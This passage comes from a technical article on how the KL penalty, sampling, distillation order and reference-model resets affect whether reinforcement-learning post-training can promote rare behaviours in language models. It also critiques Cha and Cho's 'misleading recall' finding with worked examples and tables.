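e / (1 − e) × exp( gap/beta )

The target gets half the probability when these odds equal 1, which requires

gap = beta × log( (1 − e)/e ) ≈ beta × log(1/e)

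| Reference probability of the target | Gap needed at a beta of 0.1 | Gap needed at a beta of 1 | Average number of samples to see it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.92 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.4 | 13.8 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.1 | 20.7 | 1 billion |

The target's probability rises sharply around the threshold. If the reference model gives the target answer one time in a million and beta is 0.1, a reward 1 higher than that of the other answers raises the target's probability to 2%, and a reward 2 higher raises it to 99.8%. When the other answers earn different rewards, the gap is measured from beta × log(average of exp(r/beta)), averaged over the reference model's other answers. At a small beta, this is close to the reward of the best common alternative.

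With a 0-or-1 reward, the gap in reward between correct and incorrect answers is always 1, so the optimal policy favours a one-in-a-million behaviour only if beta is below 0.072. At 0.04, the value DeepSeek used in 2024, the optimum would favour a correct answer that the reference model gave once in 70 billion attempts. For verifiable rewards at common settings, the KL penalty is therefore rarely the reason a policy fails to adopt a rare behaviour. The penalty matters more at the larger betas used in some preference training, where it also stops the policy from adopting rare answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

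The barrier also depends on the direction of the KL. With a forward-KL penalty, the target behaviour gets half the probability when the reward gap is 2 × beta × (1 − 2e), where e is the target's probability under the reference model. At a beta of 0.1, that is about 0.2, however rare the target is. GRPO's usual penalty has, on average, the same gradient as a forward KL, so it should block rare behaviours much less than PPO's penalty does.

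### Finding the behaviour by sampling

If the reference model shows a behaviour once in a million answers, a policy that starts as a copy of it will at first show that behaviour about as rarely, whatever beta is. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure the difficulty of finding a best answer as 1 divided by the probability of a best answer, averaged over prompts. The hardest prompts dominate that average. If a model gives a best answer half the time on one prompt and once in a million times on another, the average is about 500,000.

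*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the starting probability by rewarding models for producing one film quotation. One version of the reward was all-or-nothing, and the other gave partial credit, with more for text that needed fewer single-character edits to match the quotation.

| Model | Before training | After all-or-nothing reward | After partial credit |
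|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst because it never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts. Fine-tuning it on examples of the quotation raised its starting rate to 43%, and it then reached 100% under either reward.

Partial credit helps because the model can learn one step at a time. If a correct answer takes six steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, a full success takes a million attempts on average, but the first step alone takes ten. Once training has made that step reliable, the second takes about ten more. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. When only the finished answer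 earns a reward, the number of answers to check grows as 1 divided by the model's chance of success, and it can grow exponentially with answer length where the model is no better than guessing. When every token is checked, that number grows only in proportion to length. However, partial credit doesn't reduce the KL penalty for reaching the finished answer, because moving from one in a million to near certainty still requires a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats.

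Clay and colleagues found a similar benefit on one competition mathematics problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 4% of the time. All-or-nothing reward raised this to 10%, and credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. They trained and tested on the same problem, using a judge that had been given the steps to look for, so the result shows that the model can learn to reach a rare solution but doesn't measure general mathematical skill. A low starting rate doesn't always prevent learning from all-or-nothing reward, since Qwen2-7B started at a similar rate and learned the quotation almost perfectly with it.

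### The sampling trap and the learning trap

Cha and Cho call these two obstacles the sampling trap and the learning trap. They argue that both come from a low-recall reference model, meaning one that gives almost no probability to some behaviours.

In the sampling trap, the policy rarely generates the wanted behaviour, so training has little to reinforce. Beta is only part of the cause. The policy starts with the reference model's rate of the behaviour under any beta, and a larger beta limits how far that rate can rise afterwards by keeping the policy close to the reference model. The trap also affects stored preference data if a similar model wrote the answers, but not if people wrote them.

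Cha and Cho's learning trap for PPO is based on the penalised reward for a target answer, which is the answer's reward minus beta times its log-ratio (the log of the policy's probability over the reference model's). They conclude that the penalised reward goes to minus infinity as the reference probability goes to zero, but they hold the policy's probability fixed when taking this limit. In training, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the log-ratio starts at zero and the first target answer the policy samples receives its full reward, however rare it is.

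The penalty is also finite at the optimum, where reward minus penalty is the same for every answer and is never below the reference model's average reward. The penalty on the target therefore can't exceed the amount by which its reward beats that average. If the target earns 1 and the reference model averages 0.2, the penalty is at most 0.8, whether the reference model produces the target once in a hundred answers or once in a trillion. As the target gets rarer, the optimum gives it less probability, and the penalty stays within this limit. Only a reference probability of exactly zero rules an answer out, and a language model's output layer never assigns one. The argument therefore supports only a finite barrier of beta × log(1/e).

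For DPO, the strength of the gradient on a pair of answers is proportional to σ(−z), where z is beta times the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios. Cha and Cho consider a pair in which the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer while the policy rates the two about equally, which makes z large and the gradient almost vanish. But the policy must already have moved far from the reference model to rate them that way. At the start of training, z is 0 for every pair, so σ(−z) is 0.5 and scales the gradient equally whether the preferred answer is rare or common.

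The gradient weakens as the policy moves. Suppose the reference model makes the preferred answer a million times less likely than the rejected one. By the time the policy rates them equally, σ(−z) has fallen to 0.20 at a beta of 0.1, a mild slowdown. At a beta of 0.7 it has fallen to 0.00006, about 8,000 times weaker than at the start. With a large beta, DPO can therefore stall before the policy prefers the right answer, even though it starts with a usable gradient.

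### How distillation makes rare behaviour rarer

Developers often distil a large model into a small one and then train the small one on preferences, because that costs less. In their earlier paper on distillation, Cha and Cho explain why the small model may have lost some of the large one's behaviours. The teacher usually generates the student's training text at a temperature below 1, which favours the teacher's common outputs. The student has limited capacity, and its loss weights each kind of text by how often the teacher produced it, so ignoring a rare kind barely raises the loss.

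Suppose a behaviour depends on three tokens, each with a probability of 1%, so that the teacher shows it once in a million texts. At a temperature of 0.95, each token's probability falls to about 0.79% and the behaviour becomes half as common. At 0.8, each falls to about 0.32%, and the behaviour appears about once in 31 million texts. Cha and Cho generated 10 million texts for each student, which would contain about ten examples of the behaviour at a temperature of 1, five at 0.95 and most likely none at 0.8.

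An experiment measured the effect with SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model provided the comparison distribution. A 360-million-parameter teacher trained on its text, and 135-million-parameter students trained on text the teacher generated at several temperatures. Another student trained directly on text from the largest model.

| Source of the student's training text | Overall precision | Overall recall |
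|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion model | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| Teacher at temperature 1 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Teacher at 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher at 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher at 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

Lower temperatures greatly improved precision and slightly reduced recall. The scores are presumably averages per token, since a text of several hundred tokens has a far lower total log-probability. A loss of 0.04 per token would then be about 20 nats over 500 tokens, which is not small. Recall is averaged over all text, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular behaviour has disappeared.

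### Preference training before or after distillation

If distillation makes the target rarer, training the larger model on preferences before distilling it should work better than distilling first. Cha and Cho tested both orders in a simulation with Gaussian clusters and then with SmolLM2. The high-recall reference was the 360-million-parameter model from the same kind of setup, and the low-recall reference was a 135-million-parameter model distilled from it at a temperature of 0.95.

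To define the target, they distilled the 360-million-parameter model into another 135-million-parameter model at a temperature of 0.8. The reward was higher for text to which this target model assigned a higher probability, up to a base score of 10. To make the policy less likely to repeat a few extreme texts, they reflected any score above 8.46 back below that threshold, so a score of 9 counted as 7.93. The threshold was the 90th percentile of scores for the target model's own text. Every text began with the word "The" and was at most 128 tokens long during preference training.

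In one order, Cha and Cho trained the distilled 135-million-parameter model on the reward. In the other, they trained the 360-million-parameter model first and then distilled it to 135 million parameters, so both orders ended with a model of the same size. They ran PPO and a version of DPO that generates new pairs as it trains, all with a beta of 0.7 and three random seeds.

With both methods, the model eventually collapsed into repeating a few near-identical high-scoring sentences, even at this fairly large beta, so Cha and Cho stopped early. For PPO, they chose a checkpoint where the average reward was high and the spread of rewards had not yet fallen sharply. For DPO, they chose the checkpoint with the largest gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers.

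With PPO, training before distillation gave the final model higher average reward, target precision and overall recall than distilling first. Even before its final distillation, the 360-million-parameter model had a higher reward and target precision than the final model from distilling first. With DPO, training first also gave a higher reward and target precision, but slightly lower overall recall. Cha and Cho attribute the lower recall to the last distillation step, which favours precision and which a developer could adjust through the temperature. They graph the results without giving the sizes of the differences.

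These results favour training before distillation in this setup, but they don't test the recovery of a rare behaviour. The target came from the 360-million-parameter model at a low temperature, so it consisted largely of that model's most common behaviour. A rare target would have tested the barrier, because at a beta of 0.7 a one-in-a-million behaviour would have needed a reward gap of 9.7, more than the maximum reward of 8.46.

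The two reference models differ in size as well as distillation temperature, and a larger model may simply learn the reward better. When preference training came first, a distillation step followed it, which can raise precision by itself. Training two models of the same size, distilled at different temperatures, would isolate the effect of recall. The experiment used only one beta, so it can't show whether the gap between the two orders grows with the penalty, as the barrier implies it should. Cha and Cho acknowledge that their models are small, that the reward is free of the noise in human judgements, and that one simple prompt may not represent real use.

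The case for distilling last is stronger when the reference model almost never shows the wanted behaviour. A large model that has learned the behaviour can produce thousands of examples of it, and a student can learn by imitating them, without having to find the behaviour through its own sampling and without a KL penalty.

### Resetting the reference model

Another way past the barrier is to periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, as the iterative version of GRPO does. If each round reaches its optimum, t rounds are equivalent to one round at beta/t, so the required reward gap falls to beta × log(1/e) / t. With a beta of 1 and a reward gap of 1, each round multiplies the odds of the wanted behaviour by 2.7, and a one-in-a-million behaviour passes 50% after 14 rounds. Since a lower beta has the same optimum, any advantage of resets must come from how training reaches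 it.

Huang and colleagues prove that the difference can be very large by constructing a problem on which the starting model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, yet ordinary policy-gradient training with a fixed reference needs exponentially more steps as the required accuracy increases. During training, the average reward rises while the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero. This can happen when a common, fairly good answer gains probability faster than a better one. The proof uses exact gradients, so noise isn't the cause. A fixed penalty doesn't help, because one weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy is also too weak to stop the best answer's probability from falling.

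With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. If every round gets close enough to its optimum, the final policy's average reward is within about

beta × log(average of 1/probability of a best answer) / number of rounds

of the maximum. For most prompts, no round reduces the probability of a best answer below half its starting value. Huang and colleagues extend this to simplified versions of PPO and GRPO. The number of samples in their guarantee still grows in proportion to the average of 1/probability, so resets leave the sampling problem where it was.

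Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering beta each round did worse than resets. They divided the original beta by the round number, so both methods had the same optimum in every round if the earlier rounds converged. They explain the difference by arguing that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was reliable in the previous round, while the schedule only loosens the tie to the original model.

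The best-known use of resets is ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer methods, ProRL's developers introduced resets because the accumulated KL from a fixed reference came to dominate the objective after a few hundred steps. *Scaling Up RL*, a related NVIDIA report by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), describes a long run with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer state. After the first reset, scores began to improve again with all other settings unchanged. Over the full run, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 13.9 on coding.

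Beta was only 0.0001 in that run. At that value, even a one-in-a-billion behaviour needs a reward gap of just 0.002, so the resets can't have helped by reducing the gap needed at the optimum. They may have helped by removing occasional large updates caused by the KL estimate, or by clearing the optimizer. Later resets came with new data, more samples per prompt or a longer context, so their own effect is hard to judge.

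### Does training go beyond the base model?

Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

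On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones, although this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions more frequent and added no new ones. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, by training on its solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

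Sampling is a better explanation for these results than the KL barrier. Yue and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt, and a solution with a probability of one in a thousand appears in fewer than 1% of such groups. Drawing 32 answers improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. The KL barrier can't explain the results, because the main training runs had no KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added one with a beta of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

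One reply is that pass@k gives the base model credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that training then helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing therefore doesn't account for those successes, though it may matter more on other benchmarks. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) supports Yue and colleagues, finding that current training mostly preserves the base model's range of solutions without expanding it. ProRL's developers, as summarised in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026),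 argue instead that with long enough training, a model can solve some problems that its base model failed even with extensive sampling.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the base model's starting point, and tests this on a task that combines two simple operations on strings of digits. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but never combined them correctly on 150 test problems, with 64 attempts at each. GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward left two of the models at zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48%. Before this training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so GRPO had some correct answers to reinforce. A small number of worked examples had a similar effect on the other two models. After 100 examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of the test problems on the first attempt, and GRPO raised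 this to 45%. GRPO also raised its pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so the model could solve more of the problems within 64 attempts.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. In a strict sense, training only changes how likely an answer is, since no answer starts with a probability of exactly zero. But a base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has a pass@1024 of 0.1%, and almost any test would record it as unable to solve the problem. If training raises that to 50%, the model has gained a new ability by the test's standard but not in the strict sense.

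## How recall can rise while the target is lost

A larger beta keeps the policy closer to its reference model. Overall recall takes no account of reward, so it can rise with beta even when the policy almost never gives the answers that the reward was meant to promote. A developer who sees only the rise may wrongly conclude that the penalty is preserving useful variety. Cha and Cho saw this pattern in a simulation and named it "misleading recall". The formula for the optimum predicts the same pattern, as an example with only four modes can show.

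### An example with four modes

Suppose the comparison distribution has four equally common modes. The fourth is the target and has a reward of 1, while the others have a reward of 0. A low-recall reference model gives the four modes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.24 and 0.01.

At a beta of 0.2, the optimum multiplies the target's weight by exp(1/0.2), or 148, which raises it from 0.01 to 1.48. The other weights still add up to 0.99, so the target gets 1.48/2.47, or 60%, of the probability. Overall recall averages the log of the policy's probability over the comparison distribution, where each mode counts for a quarter. The four logs are −1.82, −1.96, −2.33 and −0.51, which average −1.66. A policy that gives every mode 25% gets the highest possible score, −1.39.

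The table repeats the calculation for other betas and for a broader reference model. The average reward equals the target's probability in every row.

| Reference model | Beta | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Target | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-recall | Before training | 40% | 35% | 24% | 1% | −2.00 |
| Low-recall | 1 | 39% | 34% | 24% | 3% | −1.77 |
| Low-recall | 0.5 | 38% | 33% | 23% | 7% | −1.56 |
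| Low-recall | 0.2 | 16% | 14% | 10% | 60% | −1.66 |
| Low-recall | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.6% | −4.90 |
| Broader | Before training | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Broader | 0.5 | 12% | 11% | 11% | 65% | −1.72 |

At a beta of 0.1, nearly every answer gets the reward, but recall is poor because the policy produces almost no answers from three of the four modes. Raising beta to 0.2 restores those modes.

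Recall is misleading in the step from 0.2 to 0.5, where it improves by 0.09 while the target drops from 60% to 7%. The log-probability of each of the three unrewarded modes rises by 0.84 and the target's falls by 2.16. The change in recall is the average of these four changes: (3 × 0.84 − 2.16)/4 = 0.09. From 0.5 to 1, the unrewarded modes have almost nothing left to gain. Their log-probabilities rise by only 0.04 each while the target's falls by another 0.96, so recall gets worse.

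The general rule is short. If the target makes up a share w of the comparison distribution and the policy gives it probability t, then

overall recall = w × log t + (1 − w) × log(1 − t) + a constant

The constant depends on the mix of the other modes, which beta doesn't change if they all earn the same reward. This expression is highest when t equals w. In the example, recall peaks at a beta of 0.29, where the policy produces the target exactly 25% of the time. Producing the target more often than that lowers recall. Two different policies can also have the same recall, one on each side of the peak. Betas of 0.2 and 0.66 both give a recall of −1.66, but the first policy produces the target 60% of the time and the second 4%.

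Before training, the broader reference model has much better recall than the low-recall one, −1.39 against −2.00. After training at a beta of 0.5, the policy that started from the broader model has the lower recall, −1.72 against −1.56, because it learned the target, which left less probability for everything else.

### Rare targets

A target that makes up a quarter of the comparison distribution is unusually common. Suppose instead that the wanted behaviour appears in one text in 1,000, both in the comparison distribution and in the policy's output before training. If training makes the behaviour a million times rarer, overall recall falls by 0.013. If training succeeds and raises the policy's rate to 50%, overall recall falls by 0.69, about fifty times as much.

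Overall recall is an average log-likelihood, a measure with a related weakness that researchers knew about before RLHF. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a model that produces noise 99% of the time and samples from a good model the other 1%. Every real example keeps at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it, so the average log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. That is a small drop compared with the differences between models of small images, which can be thousands of nats.

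The same holds for text. If a 500-token text has an average log-probability of −4 per token, its total is −2,000. A policy that wrote nonsense 99% of the time could still give it a total of −2,004.6, which is only 0.009 lower per token. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) points out that this makes it hard to tell what has gone wrong with a model, such as whether it has dropped modes or covers them poorly.

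### Cha and Cho's simulation

Cha and Cho tested the effect of the reference model using points in a plane, where they could compute every probability. The true distribution has eight equally likely round clusters in a 3×3 grid with the centre missing. One corner cluster is the target, and the reward is highest at its centre.

They fitted a mixture of six bell curves to samples from the eight clusters and used it as the high-recall reference model. They then distilled it into a mixture of four or three bell curves, the low-recall reference model. The scores before any training on the reward were as follows:

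| Reference model | Overall precision | Overall recall | Target precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six components | −2.27 | −2.01 | −34.8 |
| Four components | −2.27 | −2.96 | −51.5 |

With eight well-separated clusters of this width, the highest possible recall is about −1.92, so the six-component model covers nearly everything. The four-component model's recall is 0.95 lower than the six-component model's. Since each cluster counts for an eighth of the average, a drop of 7.6 nats on a single cluster could explain the whole difference. Overall precision is practically the same for both models, so it doesn't reveal the lost coverage.

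As in their language-model experiment, Cha and Cho compared distilling before training on the reward with distilling after it. They used PPO, GRPO and DPO, varied beta and the number of updates, and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds.

With PPO and a beta of up to 0.5, models trained before distillation learned the target and kept a high average recall. Models distilled before training often stopped improving early, with little probability on the target. At a beta of 1 or more, distilling first sometimes gave higher average recall, but its target precision collapsed. Training first gave higher reward and target precision throughout, and its results varied much less between seeds.

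Longer training at a beta of 1 didn't help the models that were distilled first, and their reward soon levelled off. Limiting the final model to three components made these models even less stable, and many seeds lost the target. GRPO gave similar results, including occasional high recall with poor target scores, as did DPO when it generated new pairs during training.

### Did the policy spread out or stay put?

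Cha and Cho say that at large betas the policy gains its high recall "by spreading probability mass indiscriminately" instead of recovering the target. A simpler explanation is that a large beta kept the policy close to the distilled reference model, which already covered most of the clusters but not the target.

A policy that has learned nothing can easily have higher recall than one that has learned the target well. A policy that stayed identical to the four-component reference model would keep its starting overall recall of −2.96, while a policy that matched the target cluster perfectly and produced nothing else would have a recall of about −35. The second figure is an estimate. The recall of such a policy is the average log-probability of true samples under the target, which is also the target precision of the true distribution. The six-component model is close to that distribution, so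 its target precision approximates this recall.

On this account, "collapse" is also a misleading word for the low target precision. The distilled model's target precision was already −51.5 before training on the reward began, and a policy held close to that model would keep a similar score. The target would have been lost during distillation, and the policy would then have failed to learn it during training.

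Overall precision should differ between the two explanations. If the policy spread into the empty space between clusters, its precision should fall well below the reference model's −2.27, as it did for the single broad bell curve in the earlier simulation. If the policy stayed where it was, its precision should remain near −2.27.

Cha and Cho found lower and more variable precision when they distilled first, which gives their explanation some support. But they compared the final models from the two orders, not each policy with its own reference model, so the final distillation in the train-first order could account for part of the difference on both scores. Measuring the KL between each trained policy and its reference model at large betas would test directly whether the policy had stayed close to its reference model (a small KL) or spread (a large one).

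### At what beta should the target appear?

Cha and Cho's settings allow a rough estimate of where the optimum should switch to the target, which they don't calculate themselves. Each cluster has a variance of 0.05 in each direction, so the log-density of a reference component of that width falls by 10u² at a distance u from its centre. The reward at distance d from the target's centre is 10 × exp(−2d²). The target's coordinates, (1.5, −1.5), suggest a grid centred on the origin, with neighbouring clusters 1.5 apart.

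Suppose distillation has removed the target's component and the nearest surviving one is 1.5 away. Moving from there to the target's centre adds 22.5 nats to the KL term. Stopping 0.5 short adds 10 nats and gives a reward of 6.07, compared with 0.11 for staying at the surviving component. The shorter move therefore raises the objective when beta is below (6.07 − 0.11)/10, or about 0.6. This threshold falls to about 0.5 after allowing for the area around each point and the other surviving components.

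This fits the results at a beta of 1 or more, where the optimum would mostly stay with the surviving clusters. It doesn't explain why distilling first also did badly at lower betas, where the optimum should reach the target and training must have failed to reach the optimum. Cha and Cho point to the sampling trap, since samples from the distilled model landed in the high-reward region much less often than samples from the six-component model.

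But the distance of 1.5 is doubtful. The true distribution would have a target precision of about −79 with neighbouring clusters 1.5 apart, and −34.8 with clusters 1 apart, which is almost exactly what the six-component model scored. At a distance of 1, the optimum's peak slides from the neighbouring cluster towards the target as beta falls, rather than switching suddenly, and is halfway there at a beta of 1.2. If distillation had removed the neighbouring clusters too, the nearest remaining cluster would be 2 away, and the switch would come at about 0.3. A four-component model of eight clusters also needs some components that stretch over more than one cluster, which would make the target easier to reach. The arithmetic makes staying near the reference model a plausible explanation at large betas, but it can't determine the threshold.

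Trained models can also switch far from where the exact optimum does. Wang (2026), in *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?*, studies KL-penalised training of diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The reference distribution is again a mixture of bell curves, but the reward falls with the squared distance from a target point. With λ as the weight on the reward and σ² as the variance of each component, the optimum moves every component's centre halfway to the target when

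beta = 2 × λ × σ²

Narrow components therefore stay in place at smaller betas than wide ones. Wang compared two models of the shapes of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, and looked for the beta below which training lost some shapes. The threshold was 0.224 for one model and 0.003 for the other, a factor of 71. According to the formula for the optimum, the thresholds should have been about equal. Wang attributes most of the difference to the limits of the trained policy and says a larger policy trained for longer might behave differently.

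### How strong the evidence is

The four-mode example shows that misleading recall can happen even when training reaches the optimum. How often it happens in practice is much less clear. Cha and Cho report their simulation results in boxplots and words, so the size of the recall advantage at large betas is hard to judge. They say only that distilling first "sometimes" had the higher average.

The settings for the distillation are also inconsistent. Before distilling, Cha and Cho sharpen the mixture by raising each component's weight to a power and rescaling. They call this power beta too, although it is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Its value is 10 in a figure caption but 1.25 in the appendix. The four-component teacher in their earlier simulation had weights of 0.15, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.33. For that teacher, a power of 1.25 would reduce the lightest component's share from 15% to 13%, while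 a power of 10 would reduce it to 0.03%. The student would still see plenty of samples from that component at 1.25, but almost none at 10.

Misleading recall didn't appear when DPO used a fixed set of pairs sampled from the reference model, and training first had the higher overall recall at every setting. Cha and Cho suggest that, on fixed data, a broad model can shift probability to the target without the exploration that makes it forget other modes. Alternatively, both policies may have stayed close to their reference models, so the one that started with better recall kept its lead. Both explanations imply that the effect depends on the training method as well as on beta and the reference model.

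The paper's language-model experiment used only one beta, so it can't show that recall rises with beta, although its DPO runs had slightly higher recall and lower target precision. A revised version, listed at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, calls the property "distributional coverage" instead of "recall", and its abstract makes the same claims. No independent replication of the simulation seems to have appeared.

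### A similar effect in language models

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, report a related pattern on real text, although they didn't measure recall. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems using GRPO without a KL penalty and, separately, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with three random seeds for each method. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples eight answers to each problem and trains the model to imitate the shortest correct one.

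Fine-tuning raised all three broad measures of variety in every seed, and GRPO lowered all three. Out of 32 samples per problem, the number of different final answers rose by about 0.6 with fine-tuning and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Each problem has only one correct final answer, so any additional ones must be wrong. Accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points with fine-tuning and rose by about 5 with GRPO, so choosing the model with more varied answers would have meant choosing the one that had become worse at the task.

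Fine-tuning with a KL penalty gave similar results. Accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 57.1% without the penalty, and variety also rose.

Some of the extra variety was in correct solutions. Among correct solutions alone, the share of distinct three-word sequences was 0.51 with fine-tuning and 0.44 with GRPO, and cutting all the solutions to the same length hardly changed the gap. GRPO had therefore narrowed the wording of its correct solutions as well as removing wrong answers. The broad count combines these two changes, but only the narrower wording is a loss. Pass@32 was about 97% for both models, so it reflected neither change.

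### How to detect the problem

A recall score should be reported with at least the average reward and a measure of the target alone. If a program can recognise the target, the simplest such measure is the share of sampled answers that contain it. Target precision serves the same purpose if a model of the target distribution is available.

In the four-mode example, average reward equals the target's probability, so it would reveal the problem immediately. Reward alone may not be enough to detect the problem with a learned reward model, which may give partial credit to common answers or score some of them too highly. Average reward can then rise while the target stays rare.

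All of these scores should be reported for the reference model as well as for the trained one. With the low-recall reference in the example, training at a beta of 0.5 raises recall from −2.00 to −1.56 and the target from 1% to 7%. Both changes are improvements, but they are much smaller on the target than the 60% that a beta of 0.2 would reach. The starting values also help to distinguish between the possible causes:

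| Target's probability after training | Overall recall after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference model's | Close to the reference model's | The policy has hardly moved |
| Higher, up to its share of the comparison distribution | Higher | Training has filled a gap in the reference model |
| Far above that share | Lower | Training has promoted the target at the expense of other modes |
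| Lower | Higher or lower | Training has promoted something else |

The KL from the reference model is a useful check on the first row, since it should be small if the policy has hardly moved.

Results from Rath and colleagues show how a comparison without a baseline can mislead. On 100 harder competition problems, the starting model scored at least as well as every trained model at every number of attempts. Fine-tuning made the model significantly worse for up to four attempts, and GRPO made no significant difference. Without the starting model's scores, GRPO's lead over fine-tuning on the first attempt could be mistaken for an improvement from training.

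Sampling may not be practical for a very rare target. If neither the reference model nor the policy produces the target in 1,000 samples, its true rate in each could still be as high as 0.3%, so a large change could go undetected. A developer can instead compare the log-probabilities that the two models give to known examples of the target. This can detect a change in probability from one in a billion to one in a million, but only for answers worded like the examples.

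Another option is to replace the average log-probability with a measure that counts missed answers. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate the share of a comparison distribution made up of answers at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. A low share means good coverage, and N corresponds roughly to the number of attempts a user can make. In an experiment on finding routes through graphs, the forward KL kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. At large N, coverage was the better predictor of whether at least one of N attempts would succeed.

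Changing the formula doesn't help if the comparison distribution is still too broad. With N at 10 and all four modes in the comparison, the low-recall example has perfect coverage at a beta of 0.5 and misses 75% at 0.1, so the policy that rarely gives the target still scores better. Using the target alone as the comparison reverses the result. The policy at 0.5 misses the target, because 7% is less than a tenth of 100%, and the policy at 0.1 covers it. Chen and colleagues prove their link between coverage and success for a comparison policy chosen for the task.

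The measure also has to match the kind of variety that matters. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested training methods that reward varied answers to mathematics problems. All the trained models used fewer solution approaches than the base model, and none of the methods kept significantly more than ordinary GRPO. If the target is a particular approach, a score based on wording could stay high after the model has stopped using that approach.

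Comparing two reference models at the same beta can be unfair to the better one, because the resulting policies may differ in how far they have moved towards the target. Comparing them at the same target probability avoids this. In the four-mode example, the broader reference model gives the target 60% probability at a beta of 0.56, with a recall of −1.64. The low-recall model reaches 60% at a beta of 0.2, with a recall of −1.66. The broader model therefore has slightly better recall at the same target probability, although it appeared clearly worse when both used a beta of 0.5.

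## Changing the objective instead of the coefficient

Beta controls two things at once, because the reverse KL is the difference between two quantities:

KL(policy || reference) = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy is the average of −log reference(y) over the policy's answers, so it is high when those answers are unlikely under the reference model. The entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Raising beta pulls the policy towards the reference model's common answers and also rewards it for spreading its probability more widely. Beta alone can't produce the second effect without the first, so several groups have changed the objective instead.

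### Weighting entropy separately

Soft Preference Learning, proposed by Slocum and colleagues, gives the two quantities separate weights. With w as the weight on entropy, the policy trains to maximise

E[r] + w × entropy − beta × cross-entropy

When w equals beta, this is the usual objective. As in the derivation of the usual optimum, one quantity must be the same for every answer, here r(y) − w × log q(y) + beta × log reference(y). Solving for q gives

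optimum(y) ∝ reference(y)^(beta/w) × exp( r(y)/w )

Raising w above beta flattens the reference probabilities and weakens the effect of the reward. A derivation by GX-Chen and colleagues implies that adding an entropy bonus to the usual KL penalty has the same result, with w equal to beta plus the weight of the bonus.

The earlier four-answer example shows how changing the objective differs from raising beta. The answers have reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.09 and 0.01, and rewards of 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.

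| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, beta 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Usual, beta 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Separate weights, beta 0.1 and w 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Doubling beta makes B even more dominant. Doubling only the entropy weight moves probability from B to C and D. It also lowers the ratio of B to C from 4.4 to 2.1, a ratio that beta alone can't change.

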